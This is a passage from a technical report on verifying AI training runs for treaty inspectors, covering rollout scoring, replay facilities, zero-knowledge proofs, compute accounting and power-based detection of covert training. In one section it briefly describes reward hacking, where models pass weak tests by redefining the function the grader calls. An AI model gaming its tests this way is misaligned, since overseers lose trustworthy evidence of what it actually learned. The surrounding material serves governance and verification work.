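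Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, using about a million tokens per setup. More than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. An undeclared reduction of the model's weights to 4-bit numbers could be detected almost perfectly from 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory in 8-bit numbers, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

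The check was weaker when the hardware differed. For the 30-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model, Karvonen and colleagues widened the tolerance to cover honest runs on two kinds of Nvidia chip. The average δ then no longer reliably revealed a temperature of 1.1 declared as 1.0, or a sampler that chose at random between the model's two most likely tokens 1 percent of the time. With matching chips and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to reveal even the smallest changes.

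Without the shared seed, an inspector can still measure the average probability of the recorded tokens, but Karvonen and colleagues defeated that test by adjusting the temperature of a degraded model until the average was right.

Their experiments used finished models with altered settings. In reinforcement learning, the inspector would also want to know which version of the weights produced a rollout, and two versions one update apart may differ much less than a model and its 4-bit copy. Nobody has shown that scoring can tell them apart. A small error about the version hardly matters for a cap on computation, but it would matter if the developer used such an error to excuse a mismatch.

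### Choosing the tasks and seeds

A developer that picks its own sampling seeds can generate a hundred rollouts and keep the one it likes. INTELLECT-2 faced a similar problem with contributors who might choose easy tasks, so it assigned tasks by a formula based on the contributor's address, the step number and how many rollouts the contributor had already submitted, and checkers recomputed the assignments. A treaty could similarly require seeds to be derived from the committed weights and the task number. Developers also discard many rollouts for honest reasons, and the record should include those too, because the inspector has to account for the computation used to generate them.

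Jaghouar and colleagues checked the model's calculations by having contributors commit to its internal values every 32 tokens, which slowed generation by about 1 percent. A trusted computer then recomputed those values in one pass, up to 100 times faster than generation. They also checked for text written by a smaller model and for rollouts that ended too early. A rollout had to reach the maximum length or end with a stop token that the model gave a probability above 0.1.

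Karvonen and colleagues note that commitments to internal values show only that the values match the text. Somebody could write any text, run the right model over it and commit to the resulting values. This loophole matters little if the aim is to stop contributors from saving money with a cheaper model, but it is serious for a treaty inspector who suspects that the text itself is forbidden training data. INTELLECT-2 was also designed on the assumption that the trainer could be trusted and the contributors could not, whereas an inspector would mostly distrust the trainer.

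The inspector could instead demand exact agreement, at least when re-running rollouts on matched chips. Cankaya suggests storing one hash of the model's internal state at the last layer and last token of a long text, since nearly any change earlier in the calculation would alter it. The batch size affects the result, but in Cankaya's tests the contents of the other texts in the batch never did, so an inspector wouldn't need to collect all the rollouts that shared a chip. But ordinary software rounds differently when it processes a text in a single pass than when it generates token by token. An exact check would therefore have to feed in the recorded tokens one at a time, which is slower than a single pass.

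### Environments that nobody can re-run

The scoring pass takes tool results as input and checks only the tokens that the model chose, so it works even if a web page in the rollout no longer exists. An inspector has to check the page itself separately, and how well they can do that depends on what the model was interacting with.

Coding tasks are the easiest to re-run. The developer can package a task's operating system, libraries and files into one software image and put the image's hash in the training record. The inspector starts the same image and issues the recorded commands in order. The results may still vary if a program reads the clock, draws random numbers or runs several tests at once, so developers would have to control these sources of variation, as they do for training software.

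Re-running training that used web pages requires a stored copy of those pages. If network devices hashed the traffic entering the cluster, as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* proposes, the inspector could confirm that the stored bytes arrived when the developer claimed. The hashes would not show whether the developer had set up the website to supply those bytes. The inspector could fetch a sample of the pages again, but many would have changed.

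If another model took part, perhaps as a simulated customer, the inspector could score its tokens in the same way if the inspector had that model's weights. If the model belonged to an outside company, the inspector would need that company's cooperation. If people took part, the inspector would have only their recorded replies. The inspector could ask a new group of people to repeat a sample of the work and compare their average results with the recorded ones, which might expose large-scale fabrication but not a few false replies.

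Developers already keep much of this record for their own purposes. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes a reinforcement learning run with 147 environments, reports auditing 10,000 to 100,000 sessions every one to three days. The records held every tool result, reward and error. The team searched them for sessions with more than one final result, attempts to read the grader's files, and large groups of sessions with exactly the same score, which usually meant the model had found a constant answer that earned some reward. For the three best sessions in each environment, they rebuilt the finished work from the model's edits and checked what it actually did. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends saving every rollout in full, including each component of its reward.

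An inspector could run the same searches, but they are designed to find a model that exploits its environment, and the inspector has to consider that the developer may have fabricated the record. A developer could also put forbidden material into the environment's responses. Training normally adjusts the model only on the tokens it wrote, but rewarding it for restating a document would still teach it the document. The run would pass the scoring, replay and reward checks, so somebody has to review a sample of the tasks, as with any other training data.

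### Recomputing rewards

If code produced the reward, the inspector can run the code again. INTELLECT-2 took its task rewards from programs that check mathematical answers and from tests of Python code, both of which suit rerunning. A time limit can still cause a mismatch if a program finishes in time on one machine but not on another. Jaghouar and colleagues also rejected any reward outside a fixed range, a check that stops crude tampering and takes almost no computation.

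If a model judged the rollout, the inspector needs that model's weights, instructions and seed. The inspector can then score the judge's tokens in the same way as the trained model's. The final reward may be more sensitive to rounding differences than the text, since one changed token can turn a pass into a fail. When people gave the rewards, the inspector can't recompute them but can check that the developer used the recorded ratings and look for odd patterns in them.

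An inspector can reproduce a reward exactly and still be misled by it. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) describes models that learn to pass a weak test without solving the task, for example by defining their own version of the function that the grader runs. Its experiments started from models that did this in about a quarter of their training rollouts. An inspector who re-ran the grader would get the same passing scores. A developer licensed to train a model on solving programming problems could therefore follow the declared recipe exactly and still produce a model trained largely to cheat on tests.

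### Rollouts from older weights

Rollouts vary in length, and waiting for the slowest would leave many chips idle. Large systems therefore often run asynchronously, with chips generating rollouts from slightly old weights while the trainer computes newer ones. In INTELLECT-2, the servers that distributed new weights kept only the last five versions, and the system typically rejected rollouts from outdated versions. Each contributor checked its downloaded weights by comparing their hash with one the trainer had published.

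Asynchronous reinforcement learning is easier to replay than asynchronous pretraining, in which the updates arrive in an unpredictable order. The trainer still applies one update after another, and only the rollouts are late. The inspector needs to know which rollouts the trainer included in each batch and which version of the weights produced each one. If a system loads new weights in the middle of a rollout, it has to log which version produced each stretch of tokens.

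The inspector must then obtain those older versions. Each version of the hypothetical trillion-weight model takes 2 TB in 16-bit numbers, without the optimizer state, which isn't needed to generate text. As with checkpoints, the developer has to store every version unless its training is exactly repeatable.

### Generation and training engines that disagree

Even with the right weights, a reinforcement learning system may calculate different probabilities when generating rollouts than when computing gradients. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that developers usually use separate programs for the two steps, such as vLLM for rollouts and Megatron for gradients. Both load the same weights, but they use different kernels, orders of addition and number formats.

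The gaps between the token probabilities from the training and inference programs are small on average but occasionally huge. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared the two programs on the same model and found that the difference in probability reached 1.0 for a few tokens, which means one program was almost certain of a token that the other almost ruled out.

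Some mismatches come from careless record-keeping rather than arithmetic. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that converting generated tokens to text and back can yield different tokens. The developer should therefore store the token IDs themselves, along with the sampling settings, and report the probabilities the sampler used.

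Developers can reduce the effect on training by giving less weight to tokens on which the generation and training programs disagree. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes these corrections as only a partial solution. It proposes adding numbers in a fixed order, which gives identical results however many chips share a layer. vLLM's developers had also shown generation and training agreeing bit for bit.

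The agreement takes extra time. Rhyner and colleagues list reported slowdowns of 22 to 63 percent for the fixed order across chips, 25 percent for another system called IsoExec, and 60 to 110 percent for an early method that makes results independent of how many texts a chip handles at once. Cankaya notes that DeepSeek reports a negligible slowdown for its own way of achieving this independence. Exact sums, as in CertiSum, would remove the need for a fixed order.

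Bitwise agreement between the program that generates rollouts and the one that trains on them would help an inspector more than it helps a developer. Each update already runs the model over all its rollouts to compute the loss. If the weights are the same ones that generated the rollouts, and the two programs agree exactly, this pass reproduces the probabilities from which the tokens were sampled. The inspector would then only have to add the seeded noise and check whether each recorded token scores highest. Replaying one update would therefore check the generation of every rollout in it, with almost no extra computation. Rollouts from older weights would still need their own pass.

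### Checking 1 percent of the rollouts in one update

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical trillion-weight model runs one update on 10,000 rollouts. The rollouts average 20,000 tokens each, of which the model wrote 15,000 and tools returned 5,000. Each rollout includes 20 tool calls, 16 to code in a frozen software image and four to the web. The inspector samples 100 rollouts after the developer has committed to all 10,000.

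| Item | What the developer stores for the whole update | What the inspector re-runs for 100 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 800 MB | A scoring pass over 2 million tokens |
| Internal values | Up to 1.1 GB | Nothing extra, since the scoring pass produces them |
| Seeds, settings, rewards, weight versions | About 10 MB | Checks that the seeds and tasks follow the rule |
| Weights that generated the rollouts | 2 TB for each version | Loads the versions it needs |
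| Tool calls | Software images, plus copies of web responses | 1,600 calls to code, while 400 web responses get only a hash check |
| Graders | Code, or the judge model's weights | 100 rewards |

The figure for internal values assumes 7.25 bytes per generated token, the amount Karvonen and colleagues needed for a difficult case with different chips on each side. On matched chips, half a byte per token was enough.

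Scoring takes about two operations per weight per token. For 2 million tokens, that comes to 4 × 10^18 operations, or about 10 seconds on the inspector's 1,000 chips if they run at 40 percent of an H100's peak speed. Loading the weights could take longer. The 1,600 tool calls need ordinary processors, and 100 of them would finish in under two minutes if each call took five seconds. Replaying the update itself would take about 50 minutes, because it covers all 200 million tokens and includes the backward pass.

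The inspector could therefore score a few rollouts from many updates and replay only some of the updates in full. If 1 percent of the rollouts are fake, scoring 100 randomly chosen ones gives a 63 percent chance of finding a fake. If the developer fakes one rollout in a thousand throughout the run, scoring 100 from each of 30 updates gives a 95 percent chance. A single fake rollout in a single update would almost always go undetected, as a single altered batch does in pretraining.

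False alarms add up when the inspector tests rollouts one by one, but long rollouts contain more evidence and so allow a stricter threshold. The inspector should check the largest values of δ in each rollout as well as the average. Karvonen and colleagues found that measures emphasizing rare, large gaps were better at finding occasional faults, and a short inserted passage would be a fault of this kind.

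No published design combines these checks into a full replay of agentic training, in which a model works through long tasks with tools. INTELLECT-2 checked rollouts from real training, but its tasks were math problems and simple programming exercises. Inspectors' methods are least tested for the parts that seem hardest to replay, such as live web pages and human feedback.

### Rollouts that look like ordinary use

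A cluster that generates rollouts does nearly the same work as one that answers customers, so inspectors can apply a check built for customers, such as the one from Karvonen and colleagues, to training. But *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a forum post based on about a week of research, argues that covert reinforcement learning might also be hidden inside declared inference, with only a small amount of hidden computing needed for the updates. Limiting the traffic between servers would hinder this much less than it would hinder pretraining, because rollouts are mostly text.

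The post proposes recomputing a random sample of the servers' outputs with the declared model, so that output from an undeclared model would fail to match. The check has to allow some error, however, and any output within that tolerance could come from somewhere else. The post estimates that this share is about 1 percent of output in current prototypes and would have to fall below 0.01 percent, because reinforcement learning can work with a small selection of its rollouts. In one experiment it cites, results began to suffer only when the developers kept a sixteenth of the data.

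Exact recomputation, which Cankaya's results suggest is possible for inference on Nvidia chips, would close most of this gap.

The post also suggests erasing the servers' memory every few minutes, or accounting for more than 95 percent of their computation. It estimates that any one of the three measures would hold back training with current methods. An agreement that allowed inference but restricted training would depend heavily on at least one of them. When the post first appeared, its author knew of no prototype that met any of the thresholds. The author later added that recomputing outputs was probably workable and that prototypes might follow within months. The estimate assumes that developers can't quickly find training methods that need even less communication. The author expects finding such methods to take at least a year, unless AI systems are already doing much of the research.

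## Keeping weights, data and methods secret during a re-run

An inspector who re-runs a training step needs nearly everything that a rival would want to steal. For one step of the invented run, the developer has to supply a 12 TB checkpoint, the batch, the code and the settings. A company might hand these to its own country's regulator, which can be legally required to keep them secret. The risk is much greater between rival states. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya assumes that the inspector is a government working with all its domestic companies to copy the other side's weights, code and data.

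| What the replay uses | Size in the invented run | What a rival would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | 12 TB | A working copy of the model at that point in training |
| Batch | About 19 MB a step, at OPEN-1B's batch size | Samples of licensed, purchased or synthetic data |
| Code | Megabytes | Years of engineering, including custom kernels |
| Settings and architecture | A few bytes each | Methods that took many experiments to find |
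| Rollouts based on real use | Depends on the run | Customers' conversations and files |

Guards may be able to stop someone from carrying off 12 TB, but the number of layers or the learning rate would fit into a few dozen bits, so even a very slow leak could reveal it.

### From challenge to verdict

Cankaya's replay facility, inside the developer's own data center, holds at least three clusters, one for each side and one for a third party, each with a control processor that its party trusts. Only a few optical fibers connect the facility to the outside. Cankaya describes the procedure for an inference request but says the equipment could also replay training steps. If the inspector drew step 41,150, the check would go like this:

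1. The inspector sends the hash for that step over a one-way fiber. The sending end has a laser but no receiver, and the receiving end has a receiver but no laser. The developer watches the fiber through glass splitters and would see any light traveling the wrong way.
2. The developer supplies the state before the step, the batch, the code and details such as library versions. Splitters copy all of this to the three clusters.
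3. Each cluster replays the step and checks the files and the result against the developer's commitments.
4. Each cluster applies the treaty's rules, for example by searching the batch for banned material.
5. The clusters compare verdicts, and nothing leaves unless all three agree.
6. The verdict passes through a gateway that the developer controls, which turns the light into an electrical signal and back again. This removes any message hidden in the shape of the light pulses. As with the hashes from network taps, the developer also chooses when to send the verdict on, and a splitter lets the inspector confirm that nothing changed.

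If everything matches, the verdict contains only the hashes the inspector asked about. If a cluster finds banned material, it can add the hashes of the files containing it, so the inspector can identify those files without reading them.

As in any replay, a missing or altered file fails the check, and the two sides have to investigate a result that doesn't match. They also have to investigate if the clusters disagree.

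A short verdict protects the developer's secrets only if the developer also controls what the screening program checks. An inspector could write a program that reports a violation whenever the learning rate is above some value, and learn the rate by trying one value after another. The facility should therefore run only programs that both sides have signed. The developer would still have to read every program closely, because the error-handling code could contain a hidden check.

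Radio signals and power lines can carry information out of the room without any fiber. Cankaya would accept a small hidden channel from the developer's ordinary servers, because covert training would need far more bandwidth. The standard for the replay facility is much stricter, since a few leaked bits could matter there. It would need power-line filters, shielding and constant guarding. How to power it securely is still an open question.

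Cankaya suggests that the whole facility might fit into three server racks, which seems too small for checking the largest training runs. Three clusters of 1,000 chips each, with eight chips per server, would need 375 servers, and their power supply and cooling would be much harder to shield.

### The bit that a fault gives away

Suppose the inspector's processor has a back door designed to leak whether the model uses a mixture of experts. It can't add anything to the verdict, because the result would no longer match those of the other two clusters. But it can return a wrong result if the answer is yes. The clusters' results then don't match, no verdict comes out, and the people waiting outside learn one bit of information. Cankaya takes this attack from the cryptographers Yen and Joye and proposes that the two sides agree on a fault rate above which they investigate.

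The developer should count more than the number of faults, because the inspector also learns which checks failed. If 298 checks may include up to three faults, there are about 4.4 million possible patterns:

C(298,0) + C(298,1) + C(298,2) + C(298,3) = 4,410,848

Here C(298,k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 298 checks fail. One pattern out of 4.4 million can carry about 22 bits, enough to answer 22 yes-or-no questions about the model's design. That would be far too little to leak the weights, which take up 4 TB, or 32 trillion bits.

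Reporting a single result for the whole batch of checks would leak much less information. The inspector would see only "pass," "fail" or no verdict, which is at most 1.6 bits. The facility would have to release the report at a fixed time, so that a delay could not convey information.

Some faults are accidental. At the failure rate in Meta's Llama 3 training, roughly one per 50,000 chip-hours, a check using 3,000 chips for three and a half days would be interrupted about five times. Allowing no faults would therefore lead to constant investigations unless the facility could repeat an interrupted check without anyone outside knowing.

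The developer can also misuse the budget, because its own cluster can block a verdict. Suppose the developer falsified 1 percent of the steps and the inspector draws 298, which should give a 95 percent chance of detection. The sample will contain about three false steps on average. If the developer's cluster may fail three times without consequences, it can block the verdict on those steps, and the chance of detection drops to about 35 percent. After a disagreement, technicians must therefore replace the machines that disagreed, and the facility must repeat the check on the same step instead of drawing a new one.

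### What nuclear inspectors learned

Arms-control researchers faced a similar problem with warheads. A warhead's radiation reveals details of its design, so a state can't let foreign inspectors see the measurements that would prove the warhead is real. An information barrier is equipment that takes the measurements, analyzes them out of sight and shows the inspectors only a yes or a no.

Cankaya describes two such systems. CIVET analyzed detector readings with software that the parties developed together, on hardware simple enough for both to inspect completely. TRIS used custom hardware to perform a single operation on a compressed radiation spectrum. Both are good evidence that a machine can process a state's secrets and release only an agreed answer.

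Proving that the machine contained nothing else was harder. A review that Cankaya cites found no accepted method for showing that an electronic system is free of vulnerabilities. A replay facility needs some of the most complex chips in production, so neither side could inspect it as fully as it could inspect CIVET.

Cankaya proposes relying on agreement between machines from different suppliers. This works only if the machines don't all have the same flaw, so they should share as little hardware and software as possible. But they also have to reproduce the developer's result bit for bit, which is easiest with identical chips and software. Exact sums might ease this conflict, but until someone shows them working on a wider range of chips, the three clusters would probably have more in common than a cautious government would like.

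### One shared facility or one at each site

A treaty could instead set up a single replay facility that all parties guard together. Baker and colleagues discuss facilities of this kind, small clusters that rivals could secure jointly. The table compares the two arrangements for the invented run, with 298 single-step checks and three clusters of 1,000 chips for each chip model.

| | Shared facility | Facility at each site |
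|---|---|---|
| What leaves the developer's site | About 3.6 PB of encrypted checkpoints, plus batches and code | Hashes and a verdict |
| Places to guard | One, or a few | One for each monitored data center |
| Machines | 3,000 chips for each model that any developer uses | 3,000 chips at each site, all of the local model |
| Who supplies them | All the parties, or the host country | Mostly the developer, with the inspector's and third party's control processors |
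| Main danger | Someone copies the data in transit or breaks the encryption later | One badly guarded site leaks |

Shipping 3.6 PB is easy, since it fits on about 128 drives of 28 TB each. The objection to shipping is that a developer can't take back a copy, and anyone who recorded the encrypted files could keep them for years and read them if the key leaked. Cankaya therefore wants confidential data to stay inside the monitored site even when encrypted, but also points out that every additional facility is another place where information could leak.

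The choice between on-site and shared facilities will probably depend on the number of data centers. Ten sites using a total of two chip models would need 30,000 chips for on-site facilities but only 6,000 for a shared one. One facility per country would be a reasonable compromise. Checkpoints would travel between sites within a country but never cross a border, and inspectors would have only a few places to guard. Companies might still object to sending their weights to a building that also serves their domestic competitors.

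### Proofs that reveal only correctness

With a zero-knowledge proof, the inspector's machines would not need to handle the secrets. The developer proves, for example, that it knows a checkpoint and a batch that match the commitments, and that the declared step turns them into the committed end state. The inspector can check the proof on an ordinary computer and learns nothing else about the checkpoint or the batch.

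This may seem impossible, but checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Most of the work in a language model is multiplying matrices. Suppose a developer claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. Repeating the multiplication takes 10^12 small multiplications. The inspector can instead pick a random column of 10,000 numbers, r, and test whether

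A × (B × r) = C × r

This check takes three matrix-by-column products, or 3 × 10^8 multiplications, and a random r will almost certainly expose any wrong entry in C. A related method called sumcheck lets the inspector run a similar check without holding the full matrices. The developer commits to the numbers, reveals only a few combinations of them and adds random values that hide the rest.

The test depends on exact arithmetic. On a real chip, C contains rounding errors, so the two sides would differ slightly even for an honest developer. Most proof systems therefore replace the model with a version that uses whole numbers. The proof then covers a slightly different model from the one that ran.

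### FlashProve and proofs of inference

FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic published on November 2, 2026, proves that a particular model gave a particular reply. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of which are active for each token.

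FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100 chip. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 MB, and a processor with 24 threads checks it in about 17 seconds. Before the first request, the provider spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights. Earlier systems were far slower. Anthropic reports that one of them, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model (Infobae, *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió*, 2026).

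Anthropic measured the overhead at roughly 70 to 95 times the chip time that vLLM needs for the same text. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that this comparison covers only prompt processing. Generating text takes longer per token than reading it, so the ratio would be smaller if measured against a complete reply.

FlashProve is fast, but it accepts at most 1,024 tokens, works only for mixture-of-experts models, and hides the weights but not the architecture. Anthropic also warns that the time a proof takes might leak information about the weights. By default, a proof covers only the token that the whole-number model rates most likely to come next. An optional mode covers every token of a reply but applies a looser test.

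The whole-number model is also a poor substitute for the one that customers use. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 stored replies from ordinary software matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, cites Anthropic's finding that the two models disagree at 6.8 percent of positions on one set of texts. If the disagreements were independent, a 100-token reply would match throughout only about once in 1,100 attempts, so Ticong's result is unsurprising. A provider using such proofs would have to serve the whole-number version to customers.

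A company that uses a whole-number version of its model loses some quality. Solberg built a similar system, Sable, whose whole-number model picks the same next token as the original at 86 percent of positions and scores within 1.6 points of it on a standard test of knowledge. Proving a reply takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing it. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

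FlashProve also limits how long one commitment can keep the weights secret. After at most 688,127 batches, or about 16 million requests at 24 to a batch, the provider has to commit again. An inspector who checks a few hundred training steps would stay far below that limit.

Song's alternative keeps the original arithmetic. The provider runs its normal software, records the numbers that pass between blocks of the calculation, and later proves that a random sample of blocks is within a rounding tolerance. One reason for this approach is to avoid a leak similar to the one caused by the deliberate fault in the replay facility. An honest provider may sometimes be unable to produce a proof because its rounding strayed too far from the whole-number model. Whether this happens depends on hidden values inside the model, and Song argues that an outsider could learn something about those values from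 enough missing proofs.

Because of this tolerance, a provider could skip almost half of the computation on every reply and still pass at Song's default settings. Lowering that share to 10 percent takes 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much proving work. One independent researcher built the system, and its main full test used a model with only 0.6 billion weights, for which a proof took 450 seconds.

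### Proofs of training

Proving a training step is harder because the proof has to cover the backward pass and the update as well as the predictions. VeriLoRA, a 2026 system, can prove a single fine-tuning step on models with up to 13 billion weights, but the step changes only a small set of added weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) puts VeriLoRA's slowdown at about 1,000 times. Baker and colleagues give an estimate of about 500,000 times for training in general.

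In a June 2026 proposal, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang claim that a different design could reduce the burden on the developer to 2 to 10 percent of the cost of training. They have not built it, but they estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips.

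In one design, the developer first commits to its data, starting weights and a private description of the training step. During the run, the chips hash six sets of intermediate values in each layer at every step, and network taps hash the traffic between servers. The inspector later picks a step and some random positions in that step's matrices. The developer re-runs the step on its own chips and feeds the intermediate values to a proving program, which checks them against the hashes and recomputes only the chosen positions.

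Most of the saving comes from that selective recomputation. If 1 percent of the entries in a matrix are wrong, the probability that a check of 4,605 random entries misses all of them is about 0.99^4,605, or 10^−20. But if only one entry in a million is wrong, the same check finds an error less than half a percent of the time. The proposal is therefore much better at catching skipped work than at catching a small, carefully placed change.

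A computation cap would be easy to add. Each proof would include a running total, F(t) = F(t−1) + the operations in step t, and the program would not produce a proof once the total passed the declared maximum. The inspector would see the total, the number of layers and roughly how large the model is, but nothing else about the design.

The estimate of 2 to 10 percent covers repeatable arithmetic (1.6 to 8.2 percent) and hashing (0.5 to 1.5 percent). Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect the proofs to take a fraction of a percent of the training budget. Nvidia's deterministic mode, released after their paper, makes the figure for repeatable arithmetic look plausible, and perhaps even too high. But the total applies only when the developer divides just the training data between chips. Dividing matrices between chips makes repeatable arithmetic much harder, and the existing settings for it cut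 bandwidth between chips by 64 to 89 percent. Frontier developers do divide matrices, so for them the estimate depends on new software that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have only sketched.

A more basic problem is that the proving program may not round the way the chips do. The proposal is meant to check the arithmetic the chip actually performed, but its rules assume that a chip adds one product at a time and rounds to the nearest value by the common standard. Cankaya's emulator showed that an A100 doesn't work this way, so a proof built on these rules would probably reject honest work on that chip. The proving program would need separate rules for every chip model, and Cankaya calls emulation inside a zero-knowledge proof an open and intricate problem.

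Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and consider the zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass the riskiest. They say nobody has shown such a proof for a model with even a million weights, and that a fundamental obstacle there would force them to rethink the protocol. They presumably mean ordinary training in the chips' own number formats, since VeriLoRA proves backward passes with whole numbers for a small set of added weights. The first version of the protocol would also leave out mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning, runs across several data centers and traffic between chips in the same server. Most of what leading developers now do involves at least one of these.

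Keeping the description of the training step private creates another difficulty. An inspector who can't read the code can't check whether it only appears to train the model, and a developer who ran such a program correctly could still produce a valid proof. The proving program accepts only a fixed list of operations, which helps, but someone would still have to show that no harmful combination of them could pass. In a replay facility, software that both sides had approved could read the code and report only whether it was acceptable.

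If proofs of whole training steps became possible, sampling would keep the added computation manageable even if proving a step were much slower than running it. Anthropic found that proving prompt processing on Llama 4 Maverick took 72 to 94 times as long as running it. If the same held for training steps, proving 298 of the invented run's 100,000 steps would add 21 to 28 percent to the developer's computation. At VeriLoRA's slowdown, proving them would take three times as much computation as the run itself. A 10 percent chance of detection may be enough to deter a cheat, and would require proving only 11 steps. That would add about 1 percent at the lower slowdowns and 11 percent at VeriLoRA's.

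## Computation that the declaration leaves out

Replay uses only the declared files, so the developer of the hypothetical trillion-weight model could pass every replay and still have trained a second, undeclared model on the same cluster. To find the second run, the inspector has to work out whether the cluster had enough spare computing capacity for it.

### Adding up a cluster's capacity

Compute accounting compares the declared operations with the most that the cluster could have done:

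achievable operations = number of chips × peak speed × time × achievable utilization

Peak speed is the figure on the chipmaker's data sheet. Real workloads run well below it because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. The last factor scales the total down to what a well-run cluster could achieve.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes a similar sum for cloud companies, which would report each customer's total to the US Bureau of Industry and Security twice a year. That sum uses the customer's actual utilization, but an inspector looking for hidden work needs the highest utilization the customer could have reached.

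If each of the 100,000 chips in the invented run has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, roughly that of an H100, the cluster's peak total over the million seconds of the run is 10^26 operations. At 45 percent utilization, it could have done 4.5 × 10^25. The declared work is 4 × 10^25, or 40 percent of the peak. That leaves 5 × 10^24 operations unexplained, about 11 percent of what the cluster could have done, so about 11,000 chips could have spent the whole run on something else.

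Inspectors can count the chips, look up their speed and test the declared operations by replay, but the 45 percent utilization figure is harder to check. If true utilization were 42 percent, 5 percent of the cluster's work would be unexplained, and if it were 50 percent, 20 percent would be. A developer with something to hide would argue for a low figure, and its engineers know the cluster better than the inspector does. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best possible utilization for a given workload and cluster as an open research problem.

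Breakdowns add to the uncertainty. If each of the hypothetical run's 550 or so expected stops idled the whole cluster for two minutes, the stops would take up 6.6 percent of the run and account for more than half of the gap. The inspector would have to check that the chips were idle at those times.

### What the declared code really costs

Replay helps reveal undeclared computation because the inspector runs the declared code and measures how long it takes. Each step of the hypothetical run occupies 100,000 chips for ten seconds, or a million chip-seconds. If 1,000 matched chips could replay a step in 900 seconds, it would need only 900,000 chip-seconds, and a tenth of the developer's chip time would be unexplained.

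An honest developer could show the same gap, because chips in a small cluster spend less time communicating, as they did in the OPEN-1B tests. The inspector therefore has to add the communication time back, either by modeling the network or by timing a few steps on the developer's full cluster.

Exact replay also confirms the batch size, the kernels and how the developer split the work. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya suggests feeding these details into a hardware simulation and comparing the predicted output with the real output. Cankaya refers to others' research on this, which is not yet published.

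Replay does not show whether the declared code is slower than it needs to be. A developer could declare inefficient code and privately use a faster version, so that the declared work seems to fill the cluster but leaves room for other work. The inspector can compare the declared code with good public software, but some honest developers also write slow code.

### What an energy reading can rule out

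Every operation uses energy, so a power meter on the building's supply might provide a separate check on the total amount of computation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work such a meter would miss, using measurements on Nvidia A100 chips.

The difficulty is that the same operation can take different amounts of energy. In 16-bit arithmetic it took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers that the chip was multiplying. The meter shows only the total, so the inspector has to accept any total that an honest run could have produced. This gives an upper limit:

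hidden work ≤ (declared work × uncertainty in its energy per operation + uncertainty in idle power) ÷ least energy per hidden operation

The hidden work must also fit into the chip time that the declared work leaves free. The limit on hidden work is highest when the declared work takes up 42 percent of the chip's peak capacity. It is then (0.42 × 1.09 + 0.132) ÷ 0.51, or about 1.16 times that capacity. The limit can exceed 1 because chips work faster in lower-precision formats than in the declared one. This worst case may be impossible in practice, but Kimpson and colleagues also ran pairs of workloads that used the same energy, although one did extra work worth 41 percent of the chip's capacity.

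Replay lets the inspector measure how much energy the declared work takes. This lowers the limit from 1.16 to 0.34 if the inspector knows the clock speed at which the developer's chips ran, but otherwise the limit stays near 1. Nobody has a deployable way to read the clock speed from outside the chip, though an antenna beside the rack might work. The 0.34 figure also assumes that the inspector's and developer's chips use nearly the same energy for the same work. If the chips come from different makers, the limit could be about 0.54.

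In the accounting example, the unexplained work was 5 percent of peak capacity, so a limit of 34 percent adds little. Kimpson and colleagues lower the limit to 5.9 percent by also assuming that the hidden work resembles the language-model calculations they measured and that idle power stays within a narrower range. They tested single chips and have no version of the formula for a whole data center.

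### Looking for the rhythm of training

A power meter may be better at showing whether training is happening at all. In most large training runs, the chips compute together at high power, then draw less while they exchange gradients. This cycle often repeats about once a second, so the cluster's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Inference has no such rhythm because requests start and finish at different times.

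The same three researchers, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector for this rhythm. It has to follow a moving target, since overheating chips and busy networks change the length of a step. They borrowed a method called Viterbi tracking from sonar and gravitational-wave research. The detector cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. For each frame it measures how far each frequency stands out from the rest, then searches for the path from frame to frame with the highest score:

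score = (sum of signal strengths along the path − sum of frequency jumps) ÷ number of frames

The penalty for jumps, which are measured in steps of a sixteenth of a hertz, keeps the path from following random peaks. A score above a threshold counts as training. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1 percent of simulated windows without a large training run would cause a false alarm.

When the developer did not try to hide, the detector caught at least 96 percent of five-minute windows. It needs only a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. A simpler test for a fixed frequency caught 98 percent when the rhythm was steady, but only 23 percent when it varied.

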